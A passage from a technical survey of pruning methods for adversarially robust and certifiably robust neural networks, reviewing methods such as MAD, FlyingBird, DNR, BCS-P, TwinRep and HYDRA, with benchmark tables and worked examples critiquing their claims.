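Removing the least salient weights was clearly best. The rest of the ranking is less convincing, since at 99% sparsity a network made of the least salient weights did better than a random one. Deleting 90% of the weights at random scored only 5.4 points lower than MAD, so retraining evidently makes up for much of a bad choice. Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) argue in *Beyond Pruning Criteria* that this is general, and that good fine-tuning often matters more for robustness than the criterion. They instead use sensitivity to attack to set the pruning ratio of each layer.

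### The attempt to reproduce MAD

Piras and colleagues could not reproduce MAD's results on CIFAR-10. They put the shortfall at about five percentage points and invited the original checkpoints, the saved weights of the trained networks. Their benchmark uses AutoAttack at 8/255, as Lee, Kim and Ro did, so the robust accuracies are directly comparable:

| Network and sparsity | Published: dense | Published: pruned | Benchmark: dense | Benchmark: pruned |
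|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 90% | 45.9% | 45.1% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| VGG-16, 99% | 45.9% | 35.0% | 40.3% | 25.9% |
| ResNet-18, 90% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 43.5% | 41.1% |

At 90% sparsity, most of the shortfall existed before pruning, because the benchmark's dense networks were 5.6 and 5.9 points less robust than the published ones. Pruning then lowered VGG-16's robustness by 0.5 points in the benchmark and 0.8 in the original paper, which supports the claim that MAD does little damage to this network at 90% sparsity. ResNet-18 lost 2.4 points in the benchmark and 1.2 in the paper. At 99% sparsity, pruning also contributes to the gap, since VGG-16 lost 14.4 points in the benchmark and 10.9 in the paper.

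The problems were worse on SVHN. Piras and colleagues had to change the training procedure, and even then training failed for ResNet-18 at every sparsity and for VGG-16 at 99%. VGG-16 at 90% sparsity reached 37.5% robust accuracy, 13 points below the published figure.

The benchmark also compared MAD with plain magnitude pruning, which takes less computation. On VGG-16, MAD beat magnitude pruning by 4.3 points at 90% sparsity and 5.6 at 95%, but lost by 1.6 at 99%. On ResNet-18, it led by 1.4 points at both 90% and 95% and trailed by 0.8 at 99%. Magnitude pruning with LAMP budgets beat MAD in five of the six cases. Unless the original checkpoints do better, there is little reason to run a separate mask search and curvature estimate on every training image.

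### Scores from batch normalization

Several methods avoid this extra computation by using a quantity the network already contains or computes. Batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers, rescales each channel's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies them by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. *Batch Normalization Assisted Adversarial Pruning* (Wei, Zhu and Xia, 2021) introduced BNAP, which multiplies each weight by its channel's γ and uses the product as the importance score. According to Piras and colleagues, the reasoning is that γ reflects how much high-frequency content the channel carries, and that adversarial changes are mainly high-frequency.

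Ordinary pruning already used γ as a sign of general importance. *Exploring Gradient Flow Based Saliency for DNN Model Compression* (2021) lists this among many criteria that are only heuristic. The shift β also matters because a channel with γ = 1 and β = −3 is almost always negative, so a ReLU sets nearly all its values to zero, even if its γ is large compared with other channels. Oh (2022), in *Batch Normalization Tells You Which Filter Is Important*, therefore combined γ and β, and found that removing filters by this score damaged a pretrained MobileNetV2 less than the other scores tested.

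BNAP scores also have a scale problem because they multiply γ by the weight. If every weight in a filter grows tenfold, batch normalization cancels the increase and the network computes essentially the same function, but all the filter's BNAP scores rise tenfold.

A large γ amplifies both the channel's useful signal and the attacker's change, so its meaning is ambiguous under attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* reports that attacks shift the distribution of a batch-normalization layer's outputs away from the statistics it learned in training, and that this makes networks more vulnerable. BNAP's score cannot distinguish channels that resist this shift from channels that pass it on.

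### Is high frequency where attacks live?

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Robust filter pruning guided by deep frequency-features for edge intelligence* that robust networks respond mostly to the low frequencies (broad, gradual changes) in the feature maps of attacked images, rather than the high frequencies (fine detail). Their method, FSRP, scores each filter by the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency content in its feature map and removes, layer by layer, the filters with the lowest ratios. The abstract reports a 14.1% improvement in robust accuracy under AutoAttack for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at a pruning ratio of 90%, but gives neither the perturbation budget nor the baseline.

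A row of four values, (3, 1, 3, 1), shows a weakness in this assumption. The row consists of a constant 2 and an alternating part of size 1, so the ratio of their squares is 4. An attack that alternately adds and subtracts 0.5 lowers the ratio to 1.8, while one that adds 0.5 to every value raises it to 6.25. Both attacks change each value by the same amount, but the score penalizes the filter for the first and rewards it for the second.

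The usual threat model allows the second kind of attack, because it limits the change to each pixel but not the frequency. Qian and colleagues' own observation suggests that this kind of attack matters more for robust networks. If such a network mostly ignores high frequencies, an attack that fools it probably has to use lower ones. High-frequency content may therefore be a fair warning sign in an ordinary network but a poor one in an adversarially trained network, where FSRP uses it.

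The frequency ratio may also work for reasons unrelated to attacks. *EZCrop Energy Zoned Channels for Robust Output Pruning* (Lin, 2022) uses the distribution of energy across frequencies to rank filters in ordinary channel pruning, so the frequency profile may partly indicate how useful a filter is in general.

### Large gradients as a reason to remove

In *Robustness-Aware Filter Pruning for Robust Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Lim, Roh and colleagues sought robustness without the heavy computation of adversarial training. They trained on a "robust dataset", a version of the training images from which earlier researchers had removed features that attacks can easily change. Their method, RFP, then uses large gradients to identify the filters that still respond to such features, and removes them. It assumes that an attacker can exploit a filter that strongly influences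 the loss.

RFP reached 52.1% accuracy against what the abstract calls one of the most powerful attacks, but the abstract doesn't name the attack, its budget, the network or the dataset. The paper reports a gain of 3.8% over training on the robust dataset alone. The size of this gain is unclear, because a master's thesis on the same method, *적대적 공격 대응 신경망을 위한 강인함 기반 필터 프루닝 방법* (Lim, 2022), gives 3.8% in its English abstract and 6.24% in its Korean one. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Modified Latent Vulnerability utilizing Feature Robustness* (Lim and Chung, 2021) changed the vulnerability penalty of ANP-VS and reported an improvement of at most 1.12%.

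FlyingBird does the opposite and restores deleted weights that have large gradients. Gradient size alone isn't enough to choose between these rules because it leaves out the sign. To first order, deleting a weight w with gradient g changes the loss by −gw. Deleting a weight of 0.5 therefore lowers the loss by 1 if its gradient is 2, but raises the loss by 1 if its gradient is −2. RFP would treat these two weights alike, although the first makes the attack more effective and the second makes it less effective.

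## Pruning while adversarial training runs

Most of the methods so far need a trained dense network. Others train the weights and choose the mask in a single run, often with a network that is sparse from the start. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) calls the second approach sparse training and treats it as an alternative to pruning.

It is harder to tell which weights matter before training finishes. Early in training, a weight's size mostly reflects its random starting value, and the attacks change as the network learns. If weights were deleted permanently at this stage, later training couldn't restore the ones removed by mistake, so most of these methods allow removed connections to grow back.

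### One cycle of pruning and regrowth

A typical method starts with a random mask that keeps k weights, and then repeats this cycle:

1. Train the k weights adversarially for a fixed number of batches, attacking the masked network.
2. Delete a fraction q of them, for example those with the smallest absolute values.
3. Restore the same number of removed connections by some other rule, giving each a starting weight of zero.
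4. Lower q, so that the mask changes less as training goes on.

Each cycle restores as many connections as it deletes, so sparsity is the same at the end of every cycle. Suppose a layer has six possible connections and keeps three, with weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.05. The gradients of the robust loss for the three removed connections are 0.02, 0.10 and −0.40. The cycle deletes the −0.05 weight and restores the connection whose gradient is −0.40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next training step moves the new weight from zero to 0.04, which lowers the robust loss by about 0.016.

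The sign of the gradient doesn't matter here. If it were +0.40, the new weight would move to −0.04 and the loss would fall by the same amount. Gradient size alone is therefore a sensible guide to which connections to restore, but not to which weights to delete.

After one step in the example, the new weight is still smaller than the one it replaced, so another round of pruning would delete it. New weights therefore need time to grow between rounds of pruning.

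### FlyingBird

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced FlyingBird, which follows this cycle. As in the example, it deletes the smallest weights and restores the connections with the largest gradients. The starting mask is random, but a formula called Ideal Gas Quotas sets how many weights each layer gets. FlyingBird changes the mask every 2,000 batches, which is about six epochs on CIFAR-10. The fraction it replaces starts at 50% and falls to zero along a cosine curve, so it is 25% halfway through training.

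A variant, FlyingBird+, also adjusts the sparsity. If the gap between robustness on training images and on held-out images has widened in most of the last five epochs, FlyingBird+ prunes more than it restores. If the validation loss has stopped changing, it restores more than it prunes.

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness late in adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, at the best epoch (chosen on validation images) and at the last of 200 epochs. Every network except the dense model is 90% sparse or has the equivalent number of weights.

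| Network | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 51.10% | 43.61% |
| Smaller dense network | 46.81% | 45.48% |
| Fixed random mask | 47.09% | 44.97% |
| Fixed random mask with Ideal Gas Quotas | 49.74% | 48.05% |
| Magnitude pruning after dense training, then retraining | 49.31% | 46.11% |
| FlyingBird | 50.97% | 48.10% |
| FlyingBird+ | 50.88% | 49.27% |

At its best epoch, FlyingBird almost matched the dense model, and at the last epoch it was 4.5 points better. If training stops at the right time, sparsity adds little robustness, but it leaves a network with a tenth of the weights.

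Results from the two fixed random masks suggest that much of FlyingBird's advantage over a plain random mask comes from its starting layer budgets. Better budgets added 2.7 points at the best epoch, and letting the connections move added another 1.2. At the last epoch, moving the connections made practically no difference. At 80% sparsity, moving them added 0.5 points at the best epoch but lowered the result by 0.4 at the last.

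Piras and colleagues attribute the method's success to finding an optimal sparsity for each layer during training. That may be true of FlyingBird+, but basic FlyingBird needs almost exactly as much computation as the fixed mask with the same starting layer budgets, which suggests its budgets hardly change.

Update frequency had a modest effect. For FlyingBird+ on the same network and attack, starting at 80% sparsity, the best robust accuracy was 51.2% with updates every 2,000 batches, 50.3% with updates every 100, and 50.1% with updates every 10,000. This fits the idea that new weights need time to grow, although updating every 100 batches gave the best result at the last epoch.

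Chen and colleagues also tested RobustBird, a related method that trains a dense network for a few epochs, fixes the magnitude mask once it stops changing much, and then trains the sparse network adversarially. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, masks from ordinary training on clean images gave up to 1.27 points more robust accuracy than masks from adversarial training, at 90% and 95% sparsity (20-step PGD, 8/255). They suggest that ordinary training develops the important connections sooner. The result casts doubt on using the robust loss to choose a mask early in training, though it applies only to masks fixed after a few epochs.

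### Moving weights between layers by momentum

FlyingBird uses a formula to set its layer budgets, whereas dynamic network rewiring (DNR) needs only a target for the whole network and moves weights between layers during training. Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues (2020) proposed DNR in *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs*.

DNR uses momentum, a running average of each weight's recent gradients. Momentum is large when the gradients keep the same sign and near zero when they keep changing sign. At the end of every epoch, DNR deletes the smallest weights in each layer. It then divides the replacements among the layers in proportion to the average momentum of their surviving weights, and within each layer restores the connections with the largest momentum.

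Suppose two layers have each lost 500 weights, and the average momentum is 0.03 in the first and 0.01 in the second. DNR restores 750 weights in the first and 250 in the second, which moves 250 weights to the layer that still has more to gain from training. The fraction of weights that DNR deletes starts at one half and falls steadily over training.

The loss combines clean images x with attacked images x̃:

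$$\beta\Big[L(\theta\odot m,\,x,\,y)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta\odot m-z\|_2^2\Big]+(1-\beta)\,L(\theta\odot m,\,\tilde x,\,y)$$

Kundu and colleagues set β to 0.5. The middle term looks like the penalty in ADMM, but z is a copy of the masked weights from the start of the epoch, so the term pulls each weight back towards its recent value and doesn't tend to shrink it to zero. DNR also drops ADMM's multipliers, because the weights and z agree at the start of every epoch.

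In the conference version, Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues (2021) compared DNR with Ye's ADMM method on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy against 7-step PGD with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Network and method | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ADMM with chosen budgets | 94.0% | 86.34% | 40.62% |
| VGG-16, ADMM with nearly uniform budgets | 94.9% | 83.87% | 32.87% |
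| VGG-16, DNR | 95.2% | 86.74% | 43.21% |
| ResNet-18, ADMM with chosen budgets | 93.2% | 87.15% | 46.57% |
| ResNet-18, ADMM with nearly uniform budgets | 94.9% | 86.10% | 42.24% |
| ResNet-18, DNR | 95.4% | 87.32% | 47.35% |

DNR was slightly better than ADMM with chosen budgets and much better than ADMM with nearly uniform budgets. This is useful because DNR finds its budgets without a separate search. However, seven-step PGD is a weak test, and Kundu and colleagues reported results from the epoch with the highest clean accuracy on the test set.

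The penalty had a surprisingly large effect. Without it, DNR's robust accuracy fell to 40.62% for VGG-16 and 45.33% for ResNet-18, and its advantage over ADMM disappeared. Yet the penalty's coefficient, ρ, was only 0.0001, compared with 0.0005 for ordinary weight decay. Unless a weight moved by more than its own size within an epoch, the penalty's pull on it was less than a fifth as strong as weight decay. Such a weak pull seems unlikely to add two or more points of robust accuracy. The paper gives no measure of spread, so variation between runs may explain part of the gain.

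### Sampling connections

Bayesian connectivity sampling (BCS-P) removes and restores connections without ranking them. In *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021) write each weight as θᵢ = sᵢwᵢ, where the sign sᵢ is fixed and training changes only the magnitude wᵢ. If wᵢ falls below zero, BCS-P removes the connection and adds another. *Balance is Essence* (2023) summarizes the rule as pruning all negative weights and growing new ones at random.

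The magnitudes follow a noisy version of gradient descent called Langevin dynamics. Apart from scaling constants, one step is

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\big[L_{\mathrm{robust}}-\log p(w)\big]+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi_i$$

where p(w) is a prior that favours sparse networks, η is the step size and ξᵢ is random noise. The prior pulls the magnitudes down, and the robust loss pushes up those of useful connections. For example, suppose the prior lowers a magnitude of 0.010 by 0.002 per step. Ignoring the noise, a connection that makes no difference to the robust loss disappears at the sixth step. It survives if the robust loss pushes its magnitude up by 0.003 per step.

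With suitable scaling, this procedure samples from a posterior distribution, which combines the prior with how well each network fits the data. The noise keeps the connections changing, so the search is less likely to get stuck with a poor mask. The term "posterior" is a little loose here because the robust loss doesn't correspond to a true likelihood. An attacker would choose a different perturbation for each possible label, so the worst-case probabilities of the ten labels add up to less than one.

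Random regrowth needs no gradients for the removed connections, but it is inefficient. At 99% sparsity, the network has 99 removed connections for every one in use, so BCS-P has to try many before it finds a particular useful one.

Özdenizci and Legenstein tested whether connections needed to move during training. They trained networks with fixed random masks, including some with the same number of connections per layer as BCS-P had reached by the end of training. They concluded that rearranging connections makes robust sparse training possible, so in their experiments good layer budgets alone weren't enough. BCS-P's layer budgets can still fail badly at extreme sparsity, as with the VGG-16 whose first layer kept only two weights.

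They also reported better results than pruning methods that start from a dense robust model. A later comparison by Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, had mixed results. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack (8/255) was 37.4% with BCS-P and 37.2% with HYDRA for VGG-16, but 40.2% and 42.8% for a wide residual network. On SVHN, BCS-P scored 19 points higher than HYDRA with the wide network, but HYDRA's results on that dataset are erratic. Piras and colleagues could not get the published BCS-P code to work, so their benchmark has no score for it.

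### Writing each weight as a product

Li and colleagues designed TwinRep, which makes most weights so small during training that deleting them does little damage. It replaces every weight θ with a product ab and trains both factors on the robust loss, with ordinary weight decay on each. After 30 of the 100 epochs, it permanently deletes the weights with the smallest products and trains the rest. Multiplying the factors together at the end gives a network of the usual form.

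Weight decay on the factors acts like a penalty on the absolute value of the weight. Decay with coefficient λ corresponds to adding λ(a² + b²)/2 to the loss. For any a and b with ab = θ,

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{2}=|ab|+\frac{(|a|-|b|)^2}{2}\ \ge\ |\theta|$$

The two sides are equal when |a| = |b| = √|θ|. A weight of 0.09 made from factors of 0.3 and 0.3 therefore has a penalty of 0.09λ, while the same weight made from 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.41λ. Since the network only uses the product, training can lower the penalty without changing any prediction by making the factors equal. Minimizing over both factors is then equivalent to solving

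$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\mathrm{robust}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

This is an l1 penalty, also known as the lasso. Ordinary weight decay pulls θ toward zero with strength λθ, which fades as the weight shrinks. The l1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight with the same strength, λ, so it can bring unimportant weights all the way to zero.

Li and colleagues describe the effect differently. They multiply the two decayed factors and get approximately θ − 2λθ, which looks like ordinary weight decay. The calculation is correct but leaves out the loss. If g is the gradient of the robust loss with respect to θ, the gradients for a and b are bg and ag. With equal-sized factors and a small learning rate η, one training step changes the weight by about

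$$\Delta\theta\approx-\eta\big[(a^2+b^2)\,g+2\lambda ab\big]=-2\eta\,|\theta|\,\big[g+\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(\theta)\big]$$

As θ shrinks, the decay and the effect of the loss gradient weaken by the same factor, so the balance between them is that of an l1 penalty. Under the formula, a weight's changes are also proportional to its size, which is why weights that have shrunk nearly to zero rarely grow back.

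The equivalence holds only if the factors are about equal when TwinRep prunes. Decay shrinks the difference between a² and b² by a constant proportion at every step, while the loss gradient leaves it unchanged to first order. By a rough calculation, with the learning rate, momentum and decay that Li and colleagues used, the difference falls to about 1% of its starting value by epoch 30.

The derivation shows that TwinRep penalizes weights, although the paper presents it as a way to avoid the conflict between robustness and sparsity in methods that do so. Doubling the parameters changes the path that training takes but adds no capacity, because the merged network can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary one. The shrinking seems very effective in practice, since a histogram of a ResNet-18's merged weights shows many within a millionth of zero.

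Pruning at the same epoch without the factors gives a direct test of their effect. These are the robust accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255:

| Sparsity | Original weights | TwinRep |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 49.1% | 49.6% |
| 90% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| 99% | 40.5% | 47.1% |

Factoring the weights slightly harms the dense network and makes little difference at 70% sparsity, but adds 6.6 points at 99%. With VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, TwinRep reached 42.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, nearly five points more than HYDRA and BCS-P in the same comparison. Piras and colleagues later measured 38.5% for TwinRep in their benchmark. On the wide residual network, however, TwinRep led HYDRA by only 0.1 points.

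### Training scores and weights together

In-train pruning combines learned scores, as in HYDRA, with weights that are still changing. Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*, give each weight or channel a trainable number M and compute its mask entry as

$$m=\mathrm{round}\big(\tfrac12\tanh(M)+\tfrac12\big)$$

The mask entry is 1 when M is positive and 0 when it is negative, so a removed weight returns if its M rises above zero again. Gradients reach M through a straight-through estimator. A penalty very similar to the one HARP later used pushes the masks towards a target size or amount of computation, rather than a ranking fixing the number of weights kept. Zhao and Wressnegger, who designed HARP, were also on Vemparala's team.

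The method saves time by training against a one-step attack from a random starting point. Each batch takes about two forward and backward passes, compared with eight for adversarial training with 7-step PGD. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 85% of the parameters removed, Vemparala and colleagues reported 6.2 points more clean accuracy than ADMM at similar robustness.

### What a single run saves

Chen and colleagues calculated that pretraining, pruning and fine-tuning a ResNet-18 magnitude-pruned to 90% sparsity took 878 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations in total. Training the dense model alone took 772 × 10¹⁷. FlyingBird took 141 × 10¹⁷, or 16% of the three-stage total.

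Those savings are mostly theoretical. The ratio of the training figure to the inference figure is the same for every network trained in a single run, so Chen and colleagues evidently calculated training compute from the number of nonzero weights rather than measuring running time. Ordinary graphics processors run only slightly faster when zeros are scattered through a layer. Without hardware that can skip those zeros, 200 epochs of FlyingBird take about as long as 200 epochs of dense training.

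How much a method could save on suitable hardware depends on what it has to compute for the removed weights:

| Method | Weights in use during training | Work on removed weights |
|---|---|---|
| BCS-P | Target number throughout | None in principle |
| FlyingBird | Target number throughout | Gradients every 2,000 batches |
| DNR | Target number throughout | Gradients and stored momentum for every batch |
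| TwinRep | All until epoch 30, with two factors each | None after pruning |
| In-train pruning | All at first, then fewer | Stored weights and mask gradients |

Memory savings during training are also limited, because most of the memory holds the values each layer computes for a batch of images. Li and colleagues found that TwinRep, which doubles the number of trained parameters, used only 1.22 times as much memory as ordinary training with 128 images per batch. The weights and their gradients therefore take up about a fifth of the memory in ordinary training, and removing nearly all of them can't save more than that. After training, every method leaves fewer weights to store.

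The saving in epochs is more dependable. TwinRep needs 100 epochs and FlyingBird 200, while the HYDRA schedule in the S2AP experiments needs 220, including pretraining. The three-stage sequence has an advantage for producing several versions of a network, because they can all start from the same dense model. Three sparsity levels would take 460 epochs with that HYDRA schedule, 600 with FlyingBird and 300 with TwinRep.

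## Pruning for guaranteed robustness

The robust accuracies so far are upper bounds on a network's true robustness, because they were measured with attacks and a better attack might lower them. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verification program finds a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the prediction. It is a lower bound, because the program may fail to find a proof for an image that is safe.

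The two limits can be far apart. In *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) adversarially trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 that had 74.0% robust accuracy against PGD with 100 steps and 100 restarts at a budget of 2/255. A leading verifier could certify only 1.5% of images at the same budget, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two figures.

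### From attacks to bounds

PGD gives an underestimate of the inner maximum of the robust loss. Certified training replaces it with an overestimate. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every pixel value the interval from x − ε to x + ε and passes these intervals through the network. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, a layer with weights W and biases b produces

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

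A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. The image has a certificate if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. In training, IBP computes the loss from the least favourable scores in the final intervals, which gives an upper bound on the loss under any attack within the budget.

The intervals are often too wide because IBP treats them as independent. Suppose two hidden units both pass on the same input, which lies between 4 and 6, and the output is the difference between the two units. This difference is always 0, but IBP gives it an interval from −2 to 2. CROWN-IBP begins training with tighter bounds and gradually switches to IBP. MixTrain combines the ordinary loss with one based on linear bounds.

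Randomized smoothing uses noise instead of bounds. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. If that class wins with probability p > ½, no change of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a certificate for length 110/255 requires p of about 0.96. That length is roughly what an attacker gets by changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255. The method estimates p from 10,000 noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in the experiments below). The certificate also covers only the majority vote, not a single run of the network.

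### HYDRA with certified losses

Sehwag and colleagues put each of these losses in place of the loss under attack and otherwise left HYDRA's mask search unchanged. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (Euclidean length 110/255 for smoothing):

| Loss and network | Method | Dense model | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, VGG-16 | Magnitude | 61.1% | 59.6% | 56.8% | 44.1% |
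| Smoothing, VGG-16 | HYDRA | 61.1% | 60.7% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| CROWN-IBP, CNN-large | Magnitude | 45.5% | 46.9% | 46.1% | 34.6% |
| CROWN-IBP, CNN-large | HYDRA | 45.5% | 47.0% | 46.2% | 39.4% |
| MixTrain, CNN-large | Magnitude | 47.7% | 47.1% | 39.3% | 25.8% |
| MixTrain, CNN-large | HYDRA | 47.7% | 49.6% | 45.3% | 35.3% |

With smoothing, HYDRA lost 6.7 points at 99% sparsity, while magnitude pruning lost 17. The table can't show which training loss tolerates pruning best, because the networks differ in size. CROWN-IBP and MixTrain worked only on small networks. CNN-large has 2.5 million weights, compared with 15.3 million in VGG-16, and keeps about 25,000 of them at 99% sparsity.

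The mask search can also turn empirical robustness into certified robustness. Sehwag's team used the smoothing loss to search for a mask in an adversarially trained VGG-16. At 50% sparsity and without fine-tuning, the pruned network had 63.6% certified accuracy, higher than that of the dense network trained for smoothing.

Several runs on SVHN collapsed. With MixTrain at 99% sparsity, both methods gave 19.6% clean accuracy and 19.6% certified accuracy on both networks tested. About 19.6% of SVHN test images show the digit 1, so these networks almost certainly classified every image as 1. No attack can change a constant prediction, so every correct prediction can be certified. HYDRA's largest reported gain, 34.1 points with MixTrain on SVHN, is over a magnitude-pruned network that had collapsed this way. Its average gain with MixTrain is 8.8 points, but 6.1 without the five comparisons that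 include a collapsed network.

HYDRA's advantage under CROWN-IBP is doubtful. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022; not the TwinRep group) ran the released HYDRA code on SVHN with CNN-large. Magnitude pruning beat HYDRA at all three sparsity levels, with 47.5% certified accuracy against HYDRA's 44.1% at 99% sparsity. In Sehwag's experiments, magnitude pruning reached 38.2% and HYDRA 42.8%. The two studies differ mostly in their magnitude pruning results, so the original baseline may have come from an unlucky run.

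### Why pruning might help a proof

CNN-large had slightly higher certified accuracy at 90% sparsity than before pruning. One possible explanation involves how the verifier handles ReLUs. If a unit's input interval lies entirely above or below zero, the ReLU is linear over that interval and the verifier can handle it exactly. If the interval contains zero, the unit is called unstable, and the verifier has to enclose the ReLU between straight lines. For an interval from −2 to 3, the upper line is at 1.2 when the input is zero, while the true output is 0. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer.

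The verifier can avoid the error by splitting the unit into two cases, one for each side of zero. But n unstable units can require up to 2ⁿ cases, and verifiers usually have a time limit. Li and colleagues argue that pruning reduces both the error and the number of cases. Deleting a weight removes an entry from |W|, which narrows the intervals in r′ = |W|r. Narrower intervals are less likely to contain zero, so there are fewer unstable units to approximate or split.

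This is only a tendency, because deleting a weight also moves the interval's midpoint. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, one between 2 and 4 and the other between −0.5 and 1.5. Its interval runs from 1.5 to 5.5, so it is stable. Without the first input, the interval is half as wide but runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the unit is unstable. Deleting a negative weight can also switch on a unit that was always off, which widens the intervals in the next layer.

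HYDRA's result under CROWN-IBP is weak evidence that narrower intervals cause the gain in certified accuracy. If they did, the gain should grow as more weights are removed, but certified accuracy was 46.1% at both 10% and 90% sparsity and barely varied in between. The additional training during mask search and fine-tuning could explain the gain just as well. The paper also reports both 46.1% and 47.0% for the network at 90% sparsity, a difference more than half as large as the gain over the dense model.

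### A more direct test

Li's team gave the idea a better test. They trained a seven-layer network, deleted the smallest 20% of its convolutional weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained, and did this 16 times. Every version therefore had the same amount of training. The verifier had 300 seconds for each of 200 test images. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255:

| Training and network | Weights kept | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
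|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, dense | 100% | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Certified, magnitude | 13% | 61.0% | 50.1% |
| Certified, HYDRA | 11% | 60.5% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial, dense | 100% | 82.4% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial, magnitude | 3% | 62.2% | 23.5% |

With certified training, pruning improved clean and certified accuracy by about seven points each. Clean accuracy is measured without the verifier, so easier verification can't explain that gain. Pruning must also have helped the training, perhaps because narrower intervals make it easier to keep the certified loss low.

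Pruning affected the adversarially trained network differently. Its certified accuracy rose from 1.5% to 23.5%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 68.6% to 55.4% (also at 2/255, with an attack that the paper doesn't specify). True robust accuracy lies somewhere between these two measures, so the pruned network is much easier to verify but quite possibly less robust. The average verification time per image fell from 279 seconds to 135, so the verifier had evidently been running out of time on almost every image with the dense model.

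The gain from certified training nearly vanished at a budget of 8/255. Magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy from 29.3% to 29.8%, and HYDRA to 29.5%. On 200 images, half a point is one image. Li and colleagues reported the best of 16 sparsity levels, chosen on the same test images, which favours the pruned networks. This selection could easily account for a gain of half a point, though probably not for a gain of seven points.

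### Does the number of unstable units matter?

Li's team also tried to reduce instability directly. For a unit with an input interval from l to u, an existing penalty called RS Loss is

$$-\tanh(1+l\,u)$$

The product lu is negative only when the interval contains zero, so the penalty pushes units towards stability. Adding RS Loss to magnitude pruning greatly reduced instability but lowered certified accuracy from 50.1% to 46.3% (CIFAR-10, 2/255). Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to RS Loss's effect on batch normalization, which disturbs training. Their version, NRSLoss, divides lu by the square of the channel's batch-normalization scale. It left more instability than RS Loss but reached 51.2% certified accuracy.

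A network with no unstable units would be a linear function of the image over the whole perturbation budget, which limits what it can represent. For example, in Han and Kim's comparison of certified training methods on a small CIFAR-10 network, plain IBP left 1.45% of units unstable and certified 49.5% of images at 2/255, while a newer method, CTBench, left 5.71% unstable and certified 58.3%.

Which units are unstable also matters, because the number of unstable units is a poor measure of the total error they cause. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen et al., 2022) replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions with learned slopes and intercepts. Deleting a unit is the special case in which both are zero. The original method chose units that were often unstable and seemed unimportant. Han and Kim instead chose units with wide intervals and large outgoing weights, which add the most error to the next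 layer. On a 17-million-parameter network, the two rules left almost the same share of units unstable (9.2% and 8.8%), but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 9.4% with the original rule and 32.3% with theirs.

### A theorem from reinforcement learning

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim about reinforcement learning, in which a network (the policy) chooses each action after observing the state of its surroundings. An attacker can change each observation by up to ε but can't change the actual state. Robustness here means that the expected total reward under attack, Ṽ, stays close to the expected total reward without an attack, V.

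The theorem covers ordinary feedforward networks with fixed weights and bounded rewards. The network must output either the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance or the probabilities of a finite set of actions. For activations such as ReLU, whose slope is at most 1, the result is

$$\max_s\,\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\}\ \le\ \alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\epsilon,\qquad \tilde L=\prod_{\ell}\min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\}$$

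The constant α depends on the rewards and how far ahead the policy looks, and c depends on the type of policy. The norms ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖_∞ are the largest column and row sums of absolute weights. The proof has three steps:

1. The loss of reward is at most α times the largest change an attack can make to the action probabilities.
2. That change is at most c times the change in the network's output.
3. The change in output is at most L̃ε, because L̃ multiplies together limits on how much each layer can amplify a change.

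Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these norms, so pruning can only lower the bound.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that an upper limit on the damage falls. The actual damage may still rise below that limit. For example, the network with two hidden units that cancel each other has an L̃ of 2, although its output never changes. Deleting one of the output weights lowers L̃ to 1.41, but the output then changes as much as the input does. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that pruning need not lower a tighter, local version of their bound, yet they state in their abstract that pruning never makes the policy less robust.

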